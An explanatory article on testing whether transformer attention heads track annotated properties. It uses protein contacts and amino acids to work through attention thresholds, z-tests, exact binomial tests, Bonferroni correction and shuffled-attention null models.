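# Testing whether attention heads track annotated properties: attention thresholds, Bonferroni correction and shuffled-attention baselines

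## Attention weights, labelled properties and the meaning of "more often than chance"

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as a sentence or a protein, by mixing information from different positions. Large language models are transformers, and biologists train the same architecture on proteins, DNA and measurements of gene activity. Attention heads carry the information between positions. Each head gives a numerical weight to every pair of positions. Anyone who can run the model can read these weights, so researchers have used them to study what a trained network has learned from its data.

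Researchers usually ask whether the pairs with the largest attention weights share some known property. In a protein, the property might be that two amino acids touch once the chain has folded. In a sentence, it might be that one word is the subject of another. Some overlap will occur by accident, so saying that a head tracks a property means that the overlap occurs more often than chance would produce. *BERTology Meets Biology* (Vig, Madani and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a test for protein models and is the source of the main definitions below.

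### Tokens, heads and weights

A model first splits its input into tokens. In English text a token is a word or part of a word, and in a protein it is usually one amino acid. The model then passes the tokens through a stack of layers, each with several attention heads working in parallel. BERT-Base, the language model that much of this research examines, has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in total.

For each token i, a head computes a weight $\alpha_{ij}$ for every token j in the sequence. It compares a vector derived from token i (the query) with a vector derived from each token j (the key), and the softmax function converts the results into positive weights that sum to 1. Each weight is token j's share of the mixture the head builds for token i.

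Suppose a sequence has five tokens, and the second assigns them, in order, the attention weights 0.08, 0.05, 0.35, 0.10 and 0.42. Token 2 then draws 42% of its mixture from token 5. A token's weights always sum to 1, so a larger weight on one token leaves less for the rest, and at most three of them can exceed 0.3. The weight from token 2 to token 5 need not equal the weight from token 5 to token 2.

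Whether a weight of 0.42 is large depends on the length of the sequence. An even spread over five tokens would give each 0.2, so token 5 gets about twice its even share. In a protein of 500 amino acids, the even share is 0.002, and a weight of 0.3 is 150 times that. In *The heads hypothesis*, Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) base their score on this comparison, dividing the average weight on the tokens of interest by the average weight on all tokens, so that a head with no preference scores 1.

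### From labels to a score

An annotated property is a label from outside the model, taken from a laboratory structure, a database or a grammatical parser. The indicator f(i,j) equals 1 when the property is present and 0 when it is absent. For a property of pairs, f depends on both tokens. Vig and colleagues count two amino acids as being in contact when they lie within 8 ångströms (less than a billionth of a metre) of each other in the folded protein but at least six positions apart along the chain. For a property of single tokens, f depends only on j, the token that receives the weight. For example, if j is a binding site, a place where the protein attaches to another molecule, f(i,j) is 1 for every i.

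The alignment score keeps the pairs whose weight exceeds a threshold θ and reports what proportion of them have the property:

$$p_\alpha(f)=\frac{\sum_{x}\sum_{i,j} f(i,j)\cdot \mathbb{1}[\alpha_{ij}>\theta]}{\sum_{x}\sum_{i,j}\mathbb{1}[\alpha_{ij}>\theta]}$$

The bracketed term is 1 for a high-attention pair and 0 otherwise, and the outer sum runs over every sequence x in the dataset. The formula pools the pairs from all sequences before dividing, so a sequence with many high-attention pairs affects the score more than a sequence with few, and one with none has no effect.

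Here is the full set of weights for the five-token example, with those above θ = 0.3 in bold.

| From \ to | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | **0.70** | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.05 | **0.35** | 0.10 | **0.42** |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 4 | **0.55** | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | **0.45** | 0.05 |

Suppose tokens 1 and 4 are in contact, as are tokens 2 and 5 (ignoring the six-position rule, which no five-token chain could satisfy). Five pairs pass the threshold, and three of them are contacts: 1 to 4, 2 to 5, and 4 to 1. The alignment score is therefore 3/5, or 60%. Two of the five pairs end at token 4, so if token 4 is the only binding site, the score for binding sites is 40%.

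Neither number means much without the property's background frequency, which is the proportion of all possible pairs that have the property. Contacts fill 4 of the 25 cells in the table, or 16%, and binding sites fill one column of five, or 20%. In Vig and colleagues' data, the background frequencies are far lower, at 1.3% for contacts and 4.8% for binding sites. A head that scored 10% on each would be at nearly eight times the background for contacts and about twice the background for binding sites.

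Even a score far above background shows only an association. Vig and colleagues say that their analysis does not establish a causal link between attention and what the model does.

### The p-value

Five pairs are very few, so the difference between 60% and 16% could be due to chance. One way to assess this is to compute a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, assuming that a stated hypothesis and everything else in the statistical model are true. The stated hypothesis is usually a null hypothesis, meaning that there is no relation.

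For the toy head, the null hypothesis is that its weights have nothing to do with contacts. Assume also that each high-attention pair is an independent draw with a 16% chance of being a contact. The probability of three or more contacts in five draws is then

$$10(0.16)^3(0.84)^2+5(0.16)^4(0.84)+(0.16)^5\approx 0.032.$$

By the common convention that calls a p-value of 0.05 or less significant, the toy head passes.

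People often read a p-value of 0.032 as a 3.2% probability that chance produced the result. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, say this interpretation is backwards, because the calculation assumes that chance alone is at work. They also stress that a p-value tests every assumption behind it at once, so a small p-value does not show which assumption failed.

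In the toy head, the pairs 1 to 4 and 4 to 1 are the same physical contact, so the five draws were not independent. If we count each pair of distinct tokens once, regardless of the direction of attention, four high-attention pairs remain. Two of them are contacts, compared with a background rate of 2 in 10. The same kind of calculation now gives p ≈ 0.18, even though the head's attention weights are unchanged.

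In large datasets, even a very small difference can be statistically significant. Suppose a head has 100,000 high-attention pairs and an alignment score of 1.5%, against a background of 1.3%. If the pairs were independent, the p-value would be below one in ten million, even though few biologists would care about an excess that small. The p-value therefore has to be read alongside the size of the difference.

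Skipping the test is no safer, because Pande and colleagues found that a head's score can vary widely between sentences, with a few extreme ones raising the average. For one head they plot, the average was above their cut-off of 3, but a test did not show that the true mean exceeded 3.

### One test per head

Researchers rarely test a single head. They score all of them and report the best, and that changes what a small p-value is worth. Suppose that none of BERT-Base's 144 heads has any relation to the property, and that each null hypothesis has exactly a 5% chance of rejection. The expected number of false positives is 144 × 0.05 = 7.2. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one is

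$$1-0.95^{144}\approx 0.999.$$

*Beyond the one-way ANOVA for ’omics data* calculates that ten independent tests already give a 40% chance of at least one false positive. The 99.9% figure assumes that the tests are independent, but the expected count of about seven false positives does not, because averages add up either way. If all 144 heads were exact copies of one another, they would all give false positives 5% of the time, and none would the rest of the time.

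In a well-known case of this error from neuroscience, researchers in 2009 put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time, run without correcting for the number of comparisons, reported regions that predicted the emotional content of the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) deliberately repeats the error on a BERT model with random, untrained weights. It correlates many directions in the model's internal activity with the sentiment of 300 film reviews, and some of the correlations have uncorrected p-values below 0.05. Its authors do not expect these correlations to survive a correction.

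The Bonferroni correction is the simplest remedy. It keeps the chance of any false positive at or below a level L by dividing L by the number of tests, m, and rejecting a null hypothesis only when its p-value is at most L/m. With 144 heads and L = 0.05, the cut-off is about 0.00035, far below the toy head's p-value of 0.032. With five high-attention pairs and a 16% background rate, a head would pass only if all five pairs had the property.

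The justification takes two steps, which *CALDERA*, a paper on bacterial genetics, lays out compactly. Let $A_h$ be the event that head h, whose null hypothesis is true, nevertheless gets a p-value of L/m or less. Then

$$P(A_1 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } A_m)\;\le\; P(A_1)+\dots+P(A_m)\;\le\; m\cdot\frac{L}{m}=L.$$

The first inequality is the union bound. Adding the separate probabilities counts any overlap between the events more than once, so the sum is never less than the probability that at least one of them happens. The second follows from the definition of a p-value. When a null hypothesis is true, the probability of a p-value of L/m or less is at most L/m. If only some of the null hypotheses are true, the sum has fewer terms and the bound still holds.

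The Bonferroni correction does not require the tests to be independent, a point that *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* describes as "contrary to popular belief". Dependence does affect how strict the correction is. The true chance of at least one false positive is about 4.9% with 144 independent tests, but 0.035% with 144 identical heads, far below the intended 5%. This extra strictness leads to missed discoveries, and *Etymologia* (2015), a short history of the correction, notes the complaint that it is too conservative when there are many tests.

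The guarantee covers dependence between tests but not within a test, because the second inequality requires each p-value to be valid. The toy head's p-value of 0.032 was not valid because one contact was counted twice, and dividing the cut-off by 144 does not correct that.

### Null models

So far "chance" has meant drawing pairs at the background frequency. A null model defines chance more generally, through a procedure that randomises the data or the model to destroy the relation under test. The researcher repeats the procedure many times, recomputes the score each time, and counts how often the randomised score equals or exceeds the real one. If that happens k times in B runs, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1). The smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so a head can pass the Bonferroni cut-off for 144 tests only if the researcher runs at least 2,879 randomisations.

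*A guide to choosing and implementing reference models for social network analysis* (2020) notes that every recipe scrambles some features of the data and keeps others, and the result depends on which. In the toy protein, the two contacts are the only pairs of tokens three places apart. A head that favoured that distance, with no sensitivity to contact, could produce the same bold cells. Permuting the weights within each row breaks the preference for distance along with everything else, so the real head will tend to beat that null. Shuffling the contact labels instead, and only among pairs at equal distance, leaves every label where it was, so the score is 60% on every run and the p-value is 1. Beating the row shuffle therefore rules out weights that fall at random within each row, but not a preference for distance.

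A null model can preserve too much of the original data, as the second shuffle shows. Ferkingstad, Holden and Sandve (2014), in *Monte Carlo Null Models for Genomic Data*, explain that preserving every feature leaves only the original data and nothing to test, while preserving too few produces randomised data that violate basic facts about the subject. They argue that preserving more usually raises the p-value, and illustrate this with a long run of coin tosses in which the first hundred seem to contain too many heads. One null model permutes the tosses freely, and the other moves them in blocks of two, which preserves any tendency for neighbouring tosses to agree. If there is such a tendency, the count of heads varies more under the second model, so the same excess is less surprising. If neighbouring tosses tend to disagree, the count varies less under the second model and the excess is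 more surprising, so they want the rule demonstrated for each problem rather than assumed.

The choice of baseline can also overturn a result on real models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports an experiment that used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity, to predict whether a film review is positive. Probes trained on a trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but they were not significantly better at any layer than probes trained on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of the same network.

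## Contacts in folded proteins: the full test, step by step

When a protein folds, two amino acids from distant parts of the chain can end up in contact. If a mutation changes one of them, the protein may keep its shape only if the other changes too, so the two positions tend to vary together across related proteins. A model trained on enough sequences could learn that pattern without any information about folded structures.

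Vig and colleagues tested whether attention heads pick out these pairs. They used the full standard procedure, with a threshold, a background frequency, a significance test with a Bonferroni correction, and a repeat of the count on shuffled attention. Their best heads scored so far above the background that flaws in the test hardly affect the conclusion about them, but the same flaws can determine the result for heads with weaker scores.

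### The models, the proteins and the exclusions

The study covers five models, none of which was trained on protein structures. TapeBert is a BERT-Base model that learned from 31 million protein sequences by predicting hidden amino acids. The other four, ProtBert, ProtBert-BFD, ProtAlbert and ProtXLNet, are larger models from the ProtTrans collection. Vig and colleagues ran each model on 5,000 proteins of known structure, containing about 1.07 million amino acids. To save memory, they cut sequences off at 512 amino acids, which shortened about 6% of them.

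The definition of a contact excludes pairs fewer than six positions apart. Without that rule, a head could score well just by attending to neighbours, since amino acids adjacent in the chain are always close in space. Conference slides by Vig and colleagues show two TapeBert heads of roughly this kind, one that attends to the previous position and another that attends five positions ahead. Both offsets are less than six, so attention at these offsets doesn't count as attention to contacts.

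BERT-style models add a marker at the start of each sequence and a separator at the end, and heads often put large weights on them. Vig and colleagues leave attention to both out of the count. They exclude the separator because earlier research had found that attention to it works as a "no-op", a place to put weight when the head has little to contribute, and the start marker because it plays no explicit part in language modelling. They also drop any head with fewer than 100 high-attention pairs across the whole dataset, because a proportion based on few pairs is unreliable.

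The best head in each model scored as follows, against a background frequency of 1.3%.

| Model | Heads in the model | Score of the top head | Multiple of background |
|---|---|---|---|
| TapeBert | 144 | 44.7% | 34 |
| ProtAlbert | 768 | 55.7% | 43 |
| ProtBert | 480 | 58.5% | 45 |
| ProtBert-BFD | 480 | 63.2% | 49 |
| ProtXLNet | 480 | 44.5% | 34 |

Vig and colleagues report p-values below 0.00001 after the Bonferroni correction for the ten highest-scoring heads in each model. The cut-off for an uncorrected p-value ranges from 0.00035 in TapeBert to 0.000065 in ProtAlbert, which has the most heads.

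### What a threshold of 0.3 counts

Vig and colleagues chose θ = 0.3 to select the pairs on which a head concentrates its attention while keeping enough pairs to analyse. The choice is a matter of judgement, and a different threshold can give a different score.

In any one head, a token can have at most three attention weights above 0.3, so a protein of L amino acids has at most 3L high-attention pairs out of L² possible pairs. For a protein of 100 amino acids, the limit is 300 of 10,000 pairs, or 3%. For one of 500, it is 1,500 of 250,000, or 0.6%. Long proteins therefore supply a larger share of the possible pairs than of the high-attention pairs, so they count for more in the background frequency than in the score.

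Vig and colleagues also define a score with no threshold. It adds up all the attention that falls on contacts and divides by all the attention:

$$\frac{\sum_{x}\sum_{i,j} f(i,j)\,\alpha_{ij}}{\sum_{x}\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}}$$

In the five-token example from the introduction, the four contact cells have weights of 0.70, 0.42, 0.55 and 0.25, which sum to 1.92. The five rows sum to 5, so the attention-weighted score is 38%, compared with 60% for the thresholded score. Much of the gap comes from token 3, which spreads its weight thinly and has no contacts. It doesn't affect the thresholded score, but it makes up a fifth of the attention-weighted score's denominator.

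The same gap appears in real data. The first version of the study discarded attention weights below 0.1 and then applied the attention-weighted formula to TapeBert. The fourth head in the last layer scored 28%, and no other head exceeded 7%. TapeBert's best score is 44.7% when the threshold is 0.3 and every remaining pair counts equally.

One reason for the difference is that larger weights in this head are more likely to fall on contacts. When Vig and colleagues sorted pairs into bins by weight, the proportion of contacts in each bin rose with the weight, with a correlation of 0.97. Among pairs with a weight above 0.9, 76% were contacts. This trend is good evidence that the head's weights carry information about contacts, because it does not depend on one choice of threshold. But the correlation describes averages over bins, so it does not measure how well the weights separate individual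 contacts from non-contacts.

The thresholded score is easier to test for significance because it is a count of successes out of a number of trials, which standard tests for proportions can handle. Those tests do not apply directly to the attention-weighted score, which is a ratio of sums of weights.

### The two-proportion z-test

Vig and colleagues calculate their p-values with a two-proportion z-test. It divides the difference between two proportions by the typical size of the difference that random sampling would produce. The first proportion is the alignment score, with $x_1$ contacts among $n_1$ high-attention pairs. The second is the background frequency, with $x_2$ contacts among all $n_2$ possible pairs. The test statistic is

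$$z=\frac{\hat p_1-\hat p_2}{\sqrt{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}},\qquad \hat p_1=\frac{x_1}{n_1},\quad \hat p_2=\frac{x_2}{n_2},\quad \hat p=\frac{x_1+x_2}{n_1+n_2}.$$

If the null hypothesis is true and the expected counts are large enough, z follows the bell-shaped normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The probability of a value above 3.39 is then about 0.00035, the Bonferroni cut-off for TapeBert's 144 heads. (This is the one-sided version of the test, which looks only for scores above the background.)

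The two samples differ enormously in size. The proteins average about 214 amino acids, so 5,000 of them contain well over 200 million ordered pairs. For a head with 10,000 high-attention pairs, $1/n_1$ is 0.0001 and $1/n_2$ is below 0.000000005. The second term is too small to matter, and the pooled proportion $\hat p$ is almost exactly the background frequency, $p_0$. The formula then reduces to

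$$z\approx\frac{\hat p_1-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n_1}}.$$

This is a one-sample test, which compares a proportion with a fixed, known number. Its sample size is the number of high-attention pairs. The hundreds of millions of background pairs make $p_0$ very precise but add almost nothing to what is known about the head.

The two-proportion formula also assumes that the samples are separate, whereas the set of all possible pairs contains the high-attention pairs. For $n_1$ pairs drawn at random from a population of $n_2$, the variance of the difference is approximately

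$$p_0(1-p_0)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}-\frac{1}{n_2}\right),$$

with a minus sign where the z-test has a plus. The overlap therefore makes the test slightly too strict. With at most three high-attention pairs per token, $n_1$ cannot exceed about 3.2 million, or less than 2% of $n_2$, so the error is negligible.

### The smallest head the rules allow

The normal approximation is good only when the expected number of successes is reasonably large. A head that just meets the minimum has 100 high-attention pairs, so at a background rate of 1.3% it would have 1.3 contacts on average by chance.

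Suppose such a head has six contacts, a score of 6%. The one-sample formula gives

$$z=\frac{0.06-0.013}{\sqrt{0.013\times 0.987/100}}\approx 4.1,$$

and a p-value of about 0.00002. This is far below the cut-off of 0.00035, so the head passes.

The approximation is unnecessary here, because the binomial distribution gives the probability exactly for independent pairs. The probability of six or more contacts is

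$$P(X\ge 6)=\sum_{k=6}^{100}\binom{100}{k}(0.013)^k(0.987)^{100-k}\approx 0.0020,$$

which is nearly six times the cut-off, so the head fails. Neighbouring counts show how far the two calculations diverge.

| Contacts among 100 pairs | z | Normal p-value | Exact binomial p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.3 | 0.0005 | 0.010 |
| 6 | 4.1 | 0.00002 | 0.0020 |
| 7 | 5.0 | 0.0000002 | 0.00035 |
| 8 | 5.9 | 0.000000002 | 0.00005 |

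With seven contacts, the exact p-value is so close to the cut-off that rounding the background frequency to 1.3% could change the result. Eight contacts are enough to pass.

The p-values from the normal approximation are too small because the binomial distribution is lopsided when successes are rare. The count cannot fall below zero but is occasionally well above 1.3, and the symmetrical normal curve puts too little probability in that upper tail. The Bonferroni correction makes this worse because it requires very small p-values, which correspond to the far tail, where the approximation is poorest.

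A minimum number of pairs is therefore only a partial safeguard. A common rule of thumb is to use the normal approximation only when at least five successes are expected, which would take about 385 pairs at a background of 1.3% but only 25 at a background of 20%. The exact binomial test avoids the problem and runs in no noticeable time.

The top heads are significant under either the approximate or the exact test. Even if TapeBert's best head had only the minimum 100 pairs, 45 contacts would give an exact p-value below $10^{-50}$. The approximation can change the result for heads near the cut-off, and therefore the number of heads counted as tracking contacts. Both tests assume that the pairs are independent, but contacts in a folded chain are not.

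### When almost any difference is significant

By contrast, a head with many high-attention pairs can pass with a score only slightly above the background, because the denominator of z shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n_1}$. At the cut-off for 144 heads and a background of 1.3%, a head with 10,000 such pairs needs a score of about 1.7% to pass, one with 100,000 needs about 1.42%, and one with a million needs about 1.34%. A million is realistic for this dataset, because a head reaches it with one high-attention pair per amino acid.

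When the margin is this thin, a head can pass for reasons that have nothing to do with contacts. Differences in protein length are one such reason. Take two proteins, of 100 and 400 amino acids, in which every amino acid touches four others. Contacts make up 4% of the possible pairs in the short protein and 1% in the long one. The long protein supplies 160,000 of the 170,000 possible pairs, so the pooled background frequency is close to its own rate:

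$$\frac{400+1{,}600}{10{,}000+160{,}000}\approx 1.18\%.$$

Suppose a head gives one large weight per token, always to a randomly chosen position. On average, 4% of the 100 pairs it marks in the short protein are contacts, as are 1% of the 400 pairs it marks in the long one. Its expected score is therefore 8/500, or 1.6%, which is about a third higher than the background even though its attention is unrelated to contacts. In a dataset with the same mix of lengths and a million high-attention pairs, z would be about 39.

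The error comes from the background frequency, which weights each protein in proportion to L², although the number of high-attention pairs a protein supplies is proportional to L. A fairer comparison would weight each protein's contact rate by that number. Shuffling the attention weights within each row has the same effect, because each protein keeps its number of high-attention pairs.

Varying lengths can explain a score slightly above background, but not one 34 times background. The evidence for contact heads is the size of their scores and the way contacts become more frequent as the attention weight increases. A p-value below 0.00001 does not distinguish a contact head from the random head, because the random head would have one too.

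Even a high alignment score doesn't show how many contacts the head misses. A head that marked only 100 pairs in the entire dataset and got 60 right would score 60%, although the dataset contains millions of contact pairs. Later researchers addressed this by measuring how well attention predicts the contacts of a whole protein.

### From one head to a contact map

The first step was to turn attention weights into a contact predictor, which Rao, Meier and colleagues did in December 2020 in *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners*. For each head, they combine the attention weights from position i to position j and from j to i into one value per pair. They then subtract the value expected from the overall attention levels of i and j, so that a position that attracts attention from everywhere does not appear to be in contact with every other position. Finally,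 a logistic regression combines the heads into one probability of contact for each pair, with a penalty that pushes the coefficients of unhelpful heads to zero.

Rao and colleagues fitted the regression on 20 proteins and tested it on 14,842 others. They used no attention threshold. For a protein of L amino acids, they took the L highest-ranked pairs and calculated what percentage were real contacts. Because the number of pairs is fixed at L, a method cannot score well by marking only a few easy ones. Their main results are for pairs at least 24 positions apart, so attention to nearby positions does not raise the score.

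| Method | Precision of the top L long-range pairs |
|---|---|
| TapeBert, regression on heads | 11.2% |
| ProtBert-BFD, regression on heads | 34.1% |
| ESM-1b, best single head | 29.3% |
| ESM-1b, average of ten heads | 38.5% |
| ESM-1b, regression on heads | 41.1% |
| Gremlin, with the larger set of related sequences | 39.3% |

ESM-1b is a protein model with 650 million parameters and 660 heads. Gremlin is an established statistical method that fits a separate model to each protein's evolutionary relatives. ESM-1b slightly outperformed Gremlin while taking only a single sequence as input.

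TapeBert's best head scored 44.7% in Vig and colleagues' test, but all its heads together reached only 11.2% here. The stricter distance rule does not explain the drop, because TapeBert also reached only about 10% on pairs 6 to 23 positions apart. More likely, the best head is often right about the few pairs it weights strongly, which are the only ones the alignment score counts, but its attention is little help in identifying contacts among the rest.

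The regression gave non-zero coefficients to 102 of ESM-1b's 660 heads. Rao and colleagues also fitted separate regressions for four ranges of distance along the chain, and 104 heads were related to contacts in only one range. One head had a strong positive relation to contacts three to five positions apart and a strong negative relation to those at least 24 apart. A score pooled over all distances would hide this specialisation.

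False positives usually lay within one to four positions of a true contact, so they might have counted as correct under a slightly different definition of contact. In one protein, the predicted pairs touched where two copies of the protein bind together, but not within a single chain. All such pairs count as misses in an alignment score, although the attention may reflect a real physical relation.

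### Contact heads in newer models

More recent work confirms that attention contains contact information and suggests that older benchmarks exaggerate how much. *Protein contacts are already in the attention* (Thorstenson, 2026) ranks heads by their precision on ten labelled proteins, averages the ten best, and uses that average to predict contacts in other proteins. The comparison method, the Categorical Jacobian, replaces each amino acid with each of the 19 alternatives and records how the model's predictions change elsewhere in the protein. It needs about 19 runs of the model per amino acid, whereas reading the attention needs one run per protein.

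If the model trained on close relatives of the test proteins, its attention may pick out their contacts better than those of unfamiliar proteins. This raises the score without changing the background frequency, and no significance test can detect it. To guard against this in the main test, Thorstenson started with 553 proteins that entered a public benchmark in or after September 2022 and removed those with close matches in a large sequence database. Of the 56 that remained, 39 were long enough to use. Thorstenson used ten to choose the heads and 29 to test them.

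On those 29 proteins, the average of ten heads from the model ESM-2-650M reached a precision of 45.9%, against 36.9% for the Categorical Jacobian. (Thorstenson counts the top L/2 long-range pairs, so these figures are not directly comparable with those in the table above.) The best single head reached 39.6%, and the average of all 660 heads reached only 16.3%, so the choice of heads matters a great deal. A more elaborate way of combining them does not seem to make much difference, since a regression fitted on 50 proteins reached 45.7%, which is well within the noise of the ten-head average.

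Thorstenson also writes that Rao and colleagues found a plain average of ten heads to be better than their regression. But in their published figures, the average scored 38.5% and the regression 41.1%. This does not affect Thorstenson's own comparison, which used a different model and far fewer test proteins.

On an older benchmark without the filter, the same average of ten heads scored 76.2%, about 30 percentage points higher. The Categorical Jacobian scored about 36 points higher there. Thorstenson treats these differences as upper limits on the effect of familiar sequences, because the newer proteins may also be harder. Vig and colleagues took their 5,000 proteins at random from a standard training set, so their scores may also be higher than the same heads would get on unfamiliar proteins.

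Some models spread contact prediction across more heads than others. In ESM-2-150M, one head was the best contact predictor for 83% of proteins. The top head was best for 45% of proteins in ESM-2-650M and only 27% in ProtT5-XL. Reporting only the top head therefore represents ProtT5-XL much less accurately than ESM-2-150M.

Some models show hardly any contact heads. On the older benchmark, the best head of ProGen2-xlarge, a causal protein model in which each position can attend only to earlier positions, reached 19.3%, compared with 67.8% for ESM-2-650M. It is uncertain whether causal attention explains the difference, because Thorstenson tested only two causal models, both from the same family, and they also differ from the other models in training data.

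### Switching contact heads off

None of these scores shows that a model uses its contact heads. To test that, researchers have to change the model's internals and see what happens. Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) did this in *RumiFold* with Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose language model they had trained further to predict protein structures. Unlike the models Vig and colleagues studied, this one learned from known structures as well as from sequences.

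Lu and colleagues scored each head by the probability that a randomly chosen contact receives more attention than a randomly chosen non-contact, where 0.5 means no relation. In a version of the model trained only to fold proteins, 39 heads scored above 0.85. With the added training switched off, no head exceeded 0.67. Setting the output of the four best contact heads to zero lowered the model's folding accuracy from 0.836 to 0.677, on a scale from 0 to 1. Zeroing four random heads instead left it at 0.832 on average, and never below 0.805 in ten draws.

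The contact score was a less reliable guide to which heads mattered when the researchers removed more of them. Once they removed 32 or more, taking out the lowest-scoring heads did at least as much damage as taking out the highest-scoring ones. A high score picked out a few heads that the model needed, but many low-scoring heads also matter for folding, in ways that their alignment with contacts does not reveal.

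Lu and colleagues also traced where the contact heads came from. Ten heads tracked contacts in all eight trained versions of the model they compared. In the original Qwen model, seven of those ten attend from a word or word fragment to an earlier copy of the same one. Only 45 of the model's 1,152 heads do this, so ten heads chosen at random would include about 0.4 of them on average. Removing the seven lowered folding accuracy by 0.18 in the versions trained only to fold, but by 0.03 to 0.04 in the version that also answers questions and in its later refinements. Lu and colleagues suggest that training on structures converted a mechanism for finding repeated text into one for finding amino acids in contact.

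## Amino acids and binding sites: what shuffling the attention does and does not rule out

A contact is a relation between two amino acids. Vig and colleagues also tested properties that belong only to the token receiving the attention. These were which of the 20 standard amino acids it is, whether it is part of a binding site, and whether it carries a post-translational modification, a chemical change made after the cell has assembled the protein. For each property, they ran the z-test and then repeated the count on shuffled attention.

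A head that scores higher than its shuffled version attends more to certain positions, but there may be a simpler explanation for this than the property being tested. For example, a head could score well on binding sites by attending to one kind of amino acid that often occurs in them.

### Null models that left nothing to count

Vig and colleagues first considered two other null models: a network with random, untrained weights, and a network trained on randomly reordered sequences. Neither produced an attention weight above 0.3 in any sequence in the dataset, so there were no high-attention pairs and the alignment score was undefined (0/0).

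For the untrained network, the softmax function explains why. Suppose a token divides its attention among 200 positions, and the raw scores that go into the softmax are all equal except one. That one position receives more than 0.3 only if its raw score exceeds the others by at least

$$\ln\!\left(\frac{0.3\times 199}{0.7}\right)\approx 4.4.$$

Raw scores in a newly initialised BERT differ by far less, so its attention is nearly even. Attention was probably also close to even in the network trained on reordered sequences. In a randomly ordered protein, no position carries more information about a hidden amino acid than any other, so concentrating attention would do little to improve the model's predictions.

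Vig and colleagues concluded that strong attention weights do not arise by chance, but that the two null models could not show whether the weights fall on any particular property. Their findings are a useful test of a proposal in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* to compare a trained network with copies that have random weights. If random copies often match the trained network's result, that result is not evidence that the network learned anything. The paper calls this kind of correction "a low bar" and also recommends that researchers report uncertainty and check whether other explanations fit equally well.

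Comparison with a randomised network works well for probes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used probes to predict each word's part of speech from BERT's internal activity. Only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on random copies of the network. Another experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Its null model kept the trained word vectors and randomised the layers above them. Probes on the word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and probes on the last random layer still explained 38%. If the baseline had been random guessing, readers could have wrongly attributed information already in the word vectors to the layers above them.

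A probe's accuracy can be measured on any network, but a thresholded attention score is undefined when a head has too few high-attention pairs. Setting undefined scores to zero would not help, because every head with enough high-attention pairs and at least one hit would then score higher than every random network. That includes a head that gives one large weight per token to a randomly chosen position. The comparison would show that training makes attention sharp, but not that sharp attention falls on binding sites.

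The comparison would be possible with a score that uses each token's largest weight, whatever its size, because an untrained network would then have a score too. That score could be high for some amino acids, since each type starts with its own random vector and an untrained head may happen to rank one type above the rest. The random copies would then show how strong an amino-acid preference can be without training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also proposes reinitialising a single block of layers, using partly trained networks and shuffling the labels, and stresses that each null model is suited to a different question.

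### What the row shuffle changes

Vig and colleagues settled on shuffling the trained model's attention weights. For each token in each head, they randomly reorder the weights that the token gives out.

| Position receiving attention | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | **0.4** | 0.0 |
| Shuffled weights | 0.2 | 0.0 | **0.4** | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Only the weight of 0.4 exceeds the threshold. Shuffling moves it from position 4 to position 3, so the token still has one high-attention pair, but with a different token. The weights still sum to 1.

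The shuffle therefore keeps each token's set of weights, and with it the number of high-attention pairs per token, per protein and per head. It destroys everything that depends on where the weights go:

- **Distance.** A head that always attends to the previous position loses that pattern.
- **Token type.** A head that attends only to proline now attends to all amino acids in proportion to their frequency in the protein.
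- **Popular targets.** If every token attends to position 27, the shuffle scatters those weights across the whole protein.

Because all of these patterns disappear together, a head can beat the shuffle by having any one of them.

### The expected score after shuffling

The average score over many shuffles follows from a short calculation. Let $k_i$ be the number of high-attention pairs that start at token i, and let $r_i$ be the proportion of positions in its row that have the property. After a random shuffle, each of the $k_i$ large weights is equally likely to land on any position, so it lands on the property with probability $r_i$. The expected number of hits from token i is $k_i r_i$. The total number of high-attention pairs does not change, so the expected score is

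$$E[\text{shuffled score}]=\frac{\sum_i k_i r_i}{\sum_i k_i},$$

where the sums run over every token in every protein.

This is a background frequency that counts each row in proportion to its high-attention pairs, so it corrects for differences in protein length. For the earlier pair of proteins with 100 and 400 amino acids, it gives 1.6%, the expected score of the head that attends at random, whereas the pooled background was 1.18%.

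The expected shuffled score can differ from the background for reasons other than protein length. In the five-token example from the introduction, contacts fill 16% of the cells (the background), but the expected shuffled score is 20%. Token 3 has no contacts and no high-attention pairs, so it lowers the background without affecting the shuffled score. The chance of three or more contacts is about 4.6% under the shuffle, compared with 3.2% under the earlier calculation.

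For a property of single tokens, every row in a protein has the same $r_i$. The expected score is then the average frequency of the property across proteins, weighted by the number of high-attention pairs the head has in each protein.

### Twenty amino acids

For each amino acid, Vig and colleagues looked for the TapeBert head with the largest share of its high-attention pairs going to that amino acid, first in the real model and then in the shuffled one. These are the amino acids with the five highest and five lowest real scores. Head 11-6 is the sixth head in the eleventh layer.

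| Amino acid | Background | Top real head | Score | Top shuffled head | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proline | 4.6% | 1-11 | 98.3% | 10-6 | 7.6% |
| Glycine | 7.1% | 2-11 | 98.1% | 11-8 | 14.6% |
| Cysteine | 1.3% | 11-6 | 83.2% | 11-6 | 9.3% |
| Aspartic acid | 5.8% | 12-6 | 79.9% | 5-4 | 10.7% |
| Methionine | 2.3% | 3-10 | 73.5% | 9-3 | 6.2% |
| Alanine | 7.9% | 12-11 | 25.5% | 11-12 | 12.1% |
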